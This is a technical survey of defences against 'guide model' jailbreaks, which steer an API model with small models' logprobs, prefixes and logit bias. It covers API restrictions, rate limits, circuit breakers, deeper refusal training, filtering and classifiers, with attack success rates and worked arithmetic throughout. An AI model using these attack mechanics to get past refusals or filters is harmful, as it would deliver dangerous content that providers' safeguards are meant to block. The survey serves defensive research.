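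If an API withheld logprobs from requests with a supplied prefix, a user could still estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly from that prefix, as Wang, Li and colleagues did. Removing prefix continuation blocks both this sampling and the direct use of logprobs after a prefix, so it is the most useful single restriction against guide models. It does not stop jailbreaks that reword the request, including the random search that uses logprobs as a score.

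### Making logprobs less informative

Reducing the number of logprobs the API returns has the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues found that JULI kept most of its gain with only five logprobs. A classifier with three labels needs at least three logprobs, so a list long enough for ordinary classification may also be long enough for the attack.

A smaller k also protects privacy. *What do your logits know?* compared the 66 to 82 highest final scores with a record of the two highest scores at every layer of the model. The final scores revealed about as much about the input as the layer-by-layer record did, and users can obtain them far more easily. When only the top 20 final scores were available, inferences about the input were less accurate but still better than chance.

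Rounding logprobs protects less than it might seem to. Suppose the target gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Rounded to whole numbers, their logprobs are 0, −3 and −4. With the guide pair from the first worked example, the full correction would give "Sure" a probability of 74%, compared with 82.5% from exact figures. The same rounding would ruin the output of a legitimate classifier. If it gives a review a 60% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative, both logprobs round to −1 and the labels appear tied.

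Random noise has a similar drawback, because it would interfere less with a guide, which makes large corrections, than with someone measuring a close decision. If the server added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logprob, "Sorry" would overtake the corrected "Sure" in about one request in 600, but the two review labels would switch order 28% of the time. If the server drew new noise for each request, averaging the results of 100 requests would also shrink the error tenfold.

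Carlini and colleagues proposed adding noise to stop the extraction of model weights, which requires many precise values. They report only preliminary experiments and warn that noise could make models less useful. The evidence on whether noise would stop guide attacks is indirect. The text-only attack worked with very rough estimates of the target's probabilities, which suggests that modest noise would not stop it.

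Computing logprobs before applying the logit bias inconveniences honest users much less. In the hot-drinks example, a user who added 5 to cocoa's logit would still see the original logprobs for tea and coffee, and learn nothing about cocoa from them. The server would also have to hide the original logprob of any token that the bias forced into the reply, which it could do by returning the placeholder value OpenAI uses for tokens outside the top 20. The bias would still affect which token appears, so a user could fall back on the slower methods that need no logprobs.

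Another proposal is to return logprobs on most requests but withhold them when a classifier flags the request as potentially harmful. This suits guide attacks because they can leave the disallowed request in plain language, which makes it easier to flag. After a false alarm, the customer still gets the answer without the logprobs, so the provider can use a more sensitive classifier than it would for blocking requests. Customers who use logprobs to study or moderate harmful text would lose the most, since the logprobs would be missing in the cases they care about. Users could also tell from the missing logprobs that the classifier had flagged their request. The amount of protection depends on the classifier, and the proposal still needs to be tested against a guide attack.

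### Withdrawing control over the reply

Refusing supplied prefixes also stops attacks that use a fixed opening, but it makes extra work for customers. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents, describes silent failures and malformed requests after Claude models stopped accepting prefixes. Agno had to add a user message whenever a conversation ended with the model's turn. *Model Migration Guide*, which covers moving between Claude models, most often recommends replacing prefixes with an output-format setting, which can produce structured data but can't resume an unfinished paragraph.

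According to Finlayson and colleagues, removing logit bias would stop exact recovery of hidden probabilities. They knew of no method that works without it. Carlini and colleagues were more cautious, noting that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits over a series of requests.

Logit bias has legitimate uses, including research that imitates fine-tuning without changing a model's weights. That research uses the same arithmetic as a guide attack, so a provider can't tell the two apart by their technique.

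One proposed compromise is to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, so publishers could still keep unwanted words out of their copy. The API would also need to return logprobs calculated without the ban. Otherwise, banning "cocoa" would raise the displayed probability of "tea", and the size of that rise would reveal the probability of "cocoa".

When a provider fixes the sampling settings, the values it chooses also matter. One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says that earlier GPT-5 models ran with top-p fixed at 0.98. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 0.5% of the time. With top-p at 0.98, every reply would open with "Sorry", however often someone repeated the request. With top-p at 1, about one reply in 200 would open with "Sure". A cut-off like this would limit what repeated sampling can reveal,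 but it would also remove some harmless variety. The effect on guide attacks is calculated, not measured.

### Limiting and watching repeated requests

Ordinary rate limits slow the recovery of complete probability distributions far more than they slow a guide attack. At a limit of 1,000 requests a minute per account, recovering every probability at each position of a 200-token reply would take between 2.7 hours and 3.5 days, depending on the method. The text-only guide attack would take about four minutes for an 80-token reply, or 17 seconds in its selective version. A limit low enough to prevent the attack would also block many businesses' normal use of the API.

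A limit on how often a user can repeat the same request would be more precise. Carlini and colleagues considered one for requests with a logit bias, but found that the server would have to store every user's requests and that an attacker could spread them over many accounts. Comparing requests across accounts would prevent this but create a privacy risk. A guided reply also grows one token at a time, so the limit would have to treat requests that share a beginning as repeats.

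A proposed detector would look for long chains of requests in which the reply grows by one token each time. It could use a comparison that providers already make, matching the beginnings of requests so that they can reuse earlier computation and charge less for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer diagnostic tools that help customers find out why a new request failed to match an earlier one. Carlini and colleagues warn that similar detectors, built for earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, have often proved vulnerable themselves.

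The other difficulty with detection is false alarms, which may become more common if logprobs are withdrawn. An honest user can read a classifier's confidence from one logprob. Without logprobs, they have to repeat the request and count the answers. Estimating a probability of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 requests, and these near-identical one-token calls form the same pattern that a detector would look for.

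Providers also need to know whom to act against, because many customers reach a model through another company's product. Since October 20, 2026, businesses that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict that customer without cutting off the whole business. On June 23, 2026, OpenAI added a dashboard that shows businesses which of their users had requests blocked. Anthropic also keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, which makes patterns across requests easier to find but reduces privacy for customers with confidential material.

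### What providers have changed

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give dates for most of the recent changes. The table lists the changes that affect what users can read or control.

| When | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Ended logprobs for text supplied by the user | None given |
| 2024 | OpenAI and Google | Made it harder or costlier to recover hidden logits | Protection against model extraction |
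| Gemini 3 models | Google | Stopped returning logprobs | Confirmed as intended, without a reason |
| By April 2026 | Anthropic | Refused reply prefixes from the Claude 4.6 models onwards | Better instruction-following made most uses unnecessary |
| April 16, 2026 | Anthropic | Refused non-default sampling settings, starting with Claude Opus 4.7 | None given |
| August 31, 2026 | Anthropic | Began refusing edited conversation histories around the model's reasoning, at first for new accounts | Protection against copying |
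| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra without logprobs or custom temperature and top-p | None given |
| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 without the option to force the use of a tool | None given |

The 2024 changes came after Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their method, which they had not yet published. They say that OpenAI and Google responded with defences like the ones in their paper. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the large number of requests needed to recover probabilities without logprobs, which they put at 800,000 for one complete distribution. They also argued that this protection would weaken over time, because once someone had mapped and published the patterns in a model's outputs, recovery would take about 33,000 requests by the same formula.

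OpenAI's later restrictions seem to follow from its models' use of reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprob settings whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning models do not support logprobs, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread. By August 2025, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. The list also included a setting that limits reply length, which has no obvious connection with jailbreaks or copying. This suggests an engineering reason, though OpenAI has not confirmed one.

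Anthropic's refusal to let customers change the sampling settings on later models may also help preserve its watermark, a hidden mark that identifies AI-written text. Anthropic warns in its release notes that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the customer has changed these settings. It does not give this as its reason for the restriction.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the clearest explanation of a restriction, in this case one meant to prevent copying. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the next message. Someone could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to reveal the reasoning, then use it to train another model. To prevent this, the API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. Anthropic started with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most abuse among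 new accounts, and extended the check to all accounts with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

Anthropic acknowledges that honest developers also edit histories, for example to shorten a long conversation. These developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed and continue the conversation. The rule therefore protects Claude's reasoning, but it does not prevent people from editing conversations in general and does not defend against guide models.

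Withdrawing forced tool use also reduces users' control over the reply. A tool is a function in the customer's software, such as a calendar search, and forcing its use made the model reply by calling it. Anthropic tells developers in *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* to describe in the prompt when a tool applies and to use structured outputs for data. The model can then choose to reply in words, including with a refusal.

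The measures these companies link to safety mostly act on content and accounts. They include classifiers that stop harmful replies and, for GPT-6 Astra, monitoring that can halt a conversation for review. The companies gave other reasons, or none, for restricting logprobs, prefixes and sampling settings. These restrictions still make guide attacks harder, but a provider that withdrew a feature for engineering reasons might restore it for the same reasons. Allowing prefixes again could make the attacks easier even if logprobs stayed hidden.

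### What honest users lose

Logprobs let users check a model's calibration, or whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the reviews that a well-calibrated classifier labels positive with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are positive. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 22, 2026, returns answers in a set format and can do some classification work. But an answer without its probability is less useful to a business deciding which cases to check.

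Without logprobs, evaluators need many more requests to measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of opening its reply to a disallowed request with a particular compliant word, and an update raises that chance to 1%. If the API returns that word's logprob, one request reveals the change. An evaluator who sees only text would expect about one compliant opening in 1,000 replies before the update and ten after it, so they would need hundreds of replies to notice the difference.

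The probability of a refusal can also help detect harmful requests. A model might open with a refusal 0.01% of the time after a request for a soup recipe and 20% of the time after a disguised request for something dangerous. It would usually answer both, but a website operator who could see the probabilities could flag the second for review. Attackers can use the same probabilities to find a way around refusals.

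Customers also use numerical outputs to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. With Finlayson and colleagues' method, a customer first learns the patterns that the model's final layer imposes on its outputs. If the probabilities later change but the patterns don't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the patterns change too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. In a test on a small open-weight model, the method distinguished one saved version from those just before and after it.

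This method needs the hidden probabilities that a provider would be trying to protect. Finlayson and colleagues think the benefits to customers outweigh the harms and would prefer providers to keep the features. But the harms they considered were copying and the exposure of company secrets, not guide attacks, which add a risk only for APIs that also give users enough control over the reply.

### Access for outside researchers

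Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to send requests and read replies. A limited number of requests can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. With token probabilities, an auditor can search for failures with more efficient attacks. With the weights, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and check, by retraining the model, whether safety training has hidden dangerous abilities.

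*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats ordinary request-and-reply access as the minimum for an audit. Such access gives evidence about the system that people actually use, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Because the paper only sets a minimum, its position is compatible with the argument that this access misses things. A provider can therefore remove logprobs from its public API without ending outside scrutiny, but it needs to give auditors another way to get them.

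Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard for such access. First, a research API could let auditors run tests on a model without copying its weights. In one version, they would develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Designing a research API that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem. Second, auditors could work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Third, contracts and laws could penalize leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

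Developers already vet some users for other purposes. OpenAI offers specialised biology and cybersecurity models to approved organisations, and Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program lets researchers request continued use of retired models. Developers could use similar checks to decide who receives logprobs or prefix continuation.

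Vetting takes time and can exclude researchers who have no institutional affiliation. It also lets developers choose who examines their products, and Casper and colleagues warn that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit outside access. An independent body could approve researchers instead, and the developer could object to particular requests that might expose the model's weights.

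## Training and filtering defences

A provider that keeps logprobs or prefix continuation in its API can still make a guide attack less useful. It can train the target so that the guide's correction has less effect, or use a filter that checks the text and blocks harmful replies, however the target came to write them. Trained defences stay with a model after its developer publishes the weights, but an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can bypass a filter.

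### Lowering the probability of harmful answers

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model's weights to make example text less likely. Zhao and colleagues tried it as a defence against their own attack. They took 100 steps on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 200 harmful requests with answers. The model lost little ability. With one solved example in the prompt, its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 32.2% to 31.5%.

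The defence lowered the success rate of the weak-to-strong attack by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The attack had worked on about 99% of requests, so it would still have worked on roughly nine in ten. For attacks that vary the sampling settings, the success rate fell by 20 to 40 points. The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 20% without naming an attack, which fits the sampling attacks better than weak-to-strong.

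The first worked example of the guide formula suggests why the two kinds of attack responded so differently. In that example, the target opened with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 8%. Suppose gradient ascent changes this to 96% and 2%. Random sampling would then produce "Sure" a quarter as often, but applying the guide pair at full strength would still produce it 53% of the time, down from 82.5%. For "Sorry" to become more likely than "Sure" at that strength, the target would have to favour it by more than 90 to one, and the attacker could respond by raising the strength.

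### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a training method that changes a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading the text and scoring the next token. On harmful answers, the training pushes this activity away from what the original model computed for the same text. On harmless text, it keeps the activity close to the original. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, its internal activity departs from the original model's and the text tends to become incoherent. In principle, the method can defend against attacks that change the opening of an answer, because it doesn't rely on the model opening with a refusal.

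Wang and colleagues tested a published version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers. The table compares its Info Scores on AdvBench requests with those of the ordinary model.

| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Forced tokens (LINT) | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| JULI, without the weights | 3.05 | 2.02 |
| JULI, with the weights | 3.44 | 2.35 |
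| Emulated disalignment | 3.02 | 3.36 |

Circuit breakers removed the whole gain from the weak-to-strong attack. This is limited evidence that they defend against it, because the 1-billion-parameter guides had done poorly even against the ordinary model. The guides also estimate the changes made by ordinary safety training, which differ from those made by circuit breakers.

JULI kept about 60% of its gain. Its network learns from the defended model's own logprobs, so it can adapt to how the defence changed them. But very few of its replies were complete answers. The number that earned full marks fell from 117 of 520 to one without access to the weights, and from 167 to six with access. Wang and colleagues conclude that JULI effectively jailbreaks the defence, but the average scores support this better than the number of full marks does. The test gave JULI every logprob, so it doesn't show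 what the attack could do to this model with only five.

Emulated disalignment scored higher against the defended model, but it draws its text from the base model, which has no circuit breakers to get past.

A different scoring method could have reversed the conclusion about circuit breakers. Replies to GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to the request, scored 0.48 on the Info Score but 4.42 from the reward model that several of these studies use. Wang and colleagues say that older measures often give high scores to gibberish, which models with circuit breakers tend to produce under attack.

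### Training refusals deeper into the reply

Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. Each of their 256 safety examples contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers also mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the original model's answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

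| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefix of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefix of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On a test of general helpfulness, the model did only slightly worse than before. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

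Qi and colleagues did not test a guide attack, but the formula suggests that the result would depend on the guides. Where both guides would continue an answer, their ratio is close to 1, so the correction leaves the target's refusal in place. This is likely deep in a reply if the small models have ordinary, shallow safety training, so a target with deeper training could still stop partway through an answer that the guides had led it to start. If the safe guide had the same deep training as the target, the two guides would also differ at those later points, and the correction would again push the target to continue. A developer that trains its small open-weight models exactly like its large API model may therefore be giving attackers better guides.

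Deeper training also has a limit. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models with harmful prefixes up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 model refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version trained to refuse later in the reply refused between 47% and 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model available through an API, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The paper describes the result as an arms race between attack depth and training depth.

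Retraining the model for an innocent purpose can also remove the protection. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the deeply trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. An API provider can avoid this by controlling the retraining, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

Newer methods train later tokens more directly. Bach and colleagues find tokens that the base model prefers more than the safety-trained model does, then train the model to score them lower after harmful text. The success rate of harmful prefixes fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B. The method was much less effective on Qwen2.5 7B, where the rate fell from 85.9% to 44.3%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that changing the order of training also made models more resistant to harmful prefixes.

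### Reasoning about the rules

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model can then refuse because of what it concluded about the request, and its refusal depends less on a habitual opening phrase. According to Lu and colleagues, OpenAI used this method for GPT-OSS 120B, which resisted every rule for combining the guide models except the hybrid one.

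With open weights, an attacker can steer the reasoning as well as the answer, or skip the reasoning. An API prevents both if it generates the reasoning on the provider's server and does not let users edit it. The training may therefore protect a model behind such an API better than the same model with public weights.

Training on later tokens can also lead a model to reason more about safety. Bach and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on 384 disallowed requests, each with a harmful prefix. The number of safe replies that discussed the safety of the request rose from nine before their training to 196 after it. Safe replies without such discussion also rose, from six to 125, so reasoning cannot account for the whole improvement.

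### Removing the knowledge

A perfect guide attack would recover the model as it was before safety training. A developer can limit the damage by removing documents on subjects such as weapons production before training begins, which makes that earlier model less dangerous.

Suppose a developer removes every lemon tart recipe from the training data and also trains the model to refuse requests for one. A guide pair might get the reply to open with "Sure, here is the recipe", but the quantities would be guesses. If an unfiltered model would give the right amount of sugar a 60% probability and the filtered model gives it 5%, guides without any information about tarts would assign it nearly equal probabilities. Their ratio would be near 1, leaving the filtered model's probability at about 5%. JULI's network would help even less, since it mostly picks out tokens that already have a high probability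 in the target model.

This defence works on open weights as well as through an API, because it leaves no safeguard for an attacker to switch off. But a user can paste the missing documents into the request, and a capable model may work out some of the missing facts from related material. A guide that had learned the recipes could also supply them, though its owner would then have little need for the target model. Filtering can also deprive honest researchers of useful knowledge. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model, so their results don't show how much less harmful a steered reply from a filtered model would be.

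### Using the arithmetic for safety

The arithmetic behind guide attacks also works in reverse. Bach and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its own base model at every step and penalised each token that the base model preferred. For those tokens,

log p_new(i) = log p_aligned(i) − α × (log p_base(i) − log p_aligned(i)) + constant

and the other tokens keep their scores, apart from the constant. This is emulated disalignment with the sign reversed. It moves the reply further from the base model.

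For example, a base model might open with "Sorry" 10% of the time, "Sure" 70% and "The" 20%, while a safety-trained version opens with them 50%, 39% and 11% of the time. The base model gives "Sure" and "The" higher probabilities than the safety-trained version does, so both words receive a penalty. A penalty strength of 1 raises "Sorry" from 50% to 64%, and a strength of 3 raises it to 85%.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty cut the success rate of four-token harmful prefixes from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and most other scores changed by less than a point. The largest loss was on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements, where the score fell from 53.3% to 48.6%, so the method needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

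The method requires a second model of the same size at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. Bach and colleagues developed their training method partly to avoid this. A provider could apply the penalty on its own server before the API returns any logprobs, but an attacker with open weights would leave it out. A four-token prefix is also much easier to counter than a guide that works against the penalty at every token. Against a guide, the outcome would depend on whether the penalty or the guide had the stronger effect.

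Lu and colleagues also mention the defensive use, but they consider jailbreaking the easiest application of the arithmetic because it tolerates the most error. An attacker can discard a bad reply and try again, whereas a provider has to apply its correction to every customer's request without making harmless answers worse.

### Filters that judge the text

A filter can detect a harmful answer regardless of which model chose the tokens. If a guide replaces "Sorry" with "Sure" and the target writes the rest, the filter receives the same kind of harmful answer that a reworded request might have produced. This is why Wang and colleagues say that content monitors are still an obstacle to using JULI against products such as ChatGPT.

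Filters suit API models because the text passes through the provider's server before the user sees it. With open weights, the user runs the software, so an attacker can delete the filter. The developer can still recommend one, and an honest company may want it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Anthropic that checks both the request and the reply. The developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model then writes training examples for each category, and the developers add translated and reworded versions. They can adapt the filter to a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

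The classifier for replies gives a new score after every token. It estimates whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold. Its training minimises

loss = λ × L_text + Σ L_harm(t)

where L_harm(t) is the error in judging the whole reply from its first t tokens, and L_text is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, which helps keep the training stable. Adding up the errors at every position rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful reply early.

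Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

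### Cheaper classifiers

The successor system needs less computation because it reuses work the target has already done. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a very simple classifier that takes the target's internal activity as input while the target generates text. For a 27-billion-parameter target, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

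The probe checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The developers can make the probe very sensitive because a false alarm from it only triggers a second check. The software averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

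The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Compute is shown relative to the first system.

| System | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
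| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues reported that their system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the first system added as much, the newest would add less than 1%. Refusals fell less than the paper's introduction suggests. The newest system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design as rebuilt for this comparison. The introduction instead compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper. Two of the intermediate systems refused less often than the newest one.

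The evidence for greater security is encouraging but limited. Testers found one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected between three and four breaches, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers.

The testers attacked by writing prompts, so the breach rates don't directly measure resistance to a guide model. Leaving the request in plain language doesn't help a guide attack get past a filter that reads the request. A probe may not read a steered target as reliably as an ordinary one, because the guide puts the target in the middle of replies that the target would rarely have written alone.

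### Using logits to grade requests

A provider can also use logits for detection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a guard model to grade a request from 0 to 9 for malice, but they don't wait for it to write a grade. They read its logits for the ten digit tokens, convert them to probabilities and calculate the average grade. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is. With equal weights, the final score is

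score = ½ × malice + ½ × (9 − harmlessness)

Suppose the guard model gives the malice grades 8, 9 and 2 probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The average is 7.7. If its average grade for harmlessness is 1.6, the final score is 7.55. A written grade of 8 would not have reflected the guard model's uncertainty. The provider can set its threshold anywhere on this finer scale, and it can use the guard model's logits internally while its public API returns none.

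SelfGrader judges the request before the target writes anything and doesn't check the reply. It can stop a guide attack whose purpose is clear from the request, but it can't catch harmful text that follows an innocent-looking request.

### Partial replies and supplied prefixes

Both of Anthropic's systems screen replies while the model is writing them. The surrounding software matters as much as the classifier. During the test of the prototype, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. The text-only guide attack produced replies of at most 80 tokens, so a delay that long could have let a whole reply through.

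Prefix continuation also makes filtering harder, because a guide attack may ask for only one new token per request. For the sixtieth token, the user supplies the first 59 tokens of the reply and the server generates the next one. A filter that scored only the new text would score a single token each time, so it has to score the request, the prefix and the new token together.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a classifier that checks the prompt first and then reads each batch of generated tokens in the context of the conversation. This should cover a supplied prefix if the software includes it in the conversation passed to the classifier, but they don't say in the main text whether it does. The issue doesn't arise with models that don't accept prefixes, such as Anthropic's newer ones.

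*Any-Depth Alignment* gives direct evidence that filters can recognise a harmful prefix when they receive the whole text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 91.0% to 94.9% of 500-token harmful prefixes, depending on the set of requests, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 95.6% to 99.6%. Both filters also raised many false alarms when they checked a model's answers to harmless questions. Llama Guard flagged 13.2% of answers on MMLU, while Granite Guardian flagged 3.1% there and 8.6% on a set of safe requests that contain alarming words. These rates are far above the 0.05% in Anthropic's test, though ordinary traffic contains fewer difficult cases.

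The paper's own method uses the target model as its filter. At intervals, the software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and a probe reads the model's internal activity at that point. The probe caught at least 99.7% of the same prefixes, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.8% on every harmless test. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate filter took nearly half a second to read 10,000 tokens.

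In its tests against jailbreak prompts, the software ran this check after every 25 generated tokens. The check would never run if each request generated only one token and the software restarted its count with each request. A provider that accepts prefixes would have to count the supplied tokens too, or check every request.
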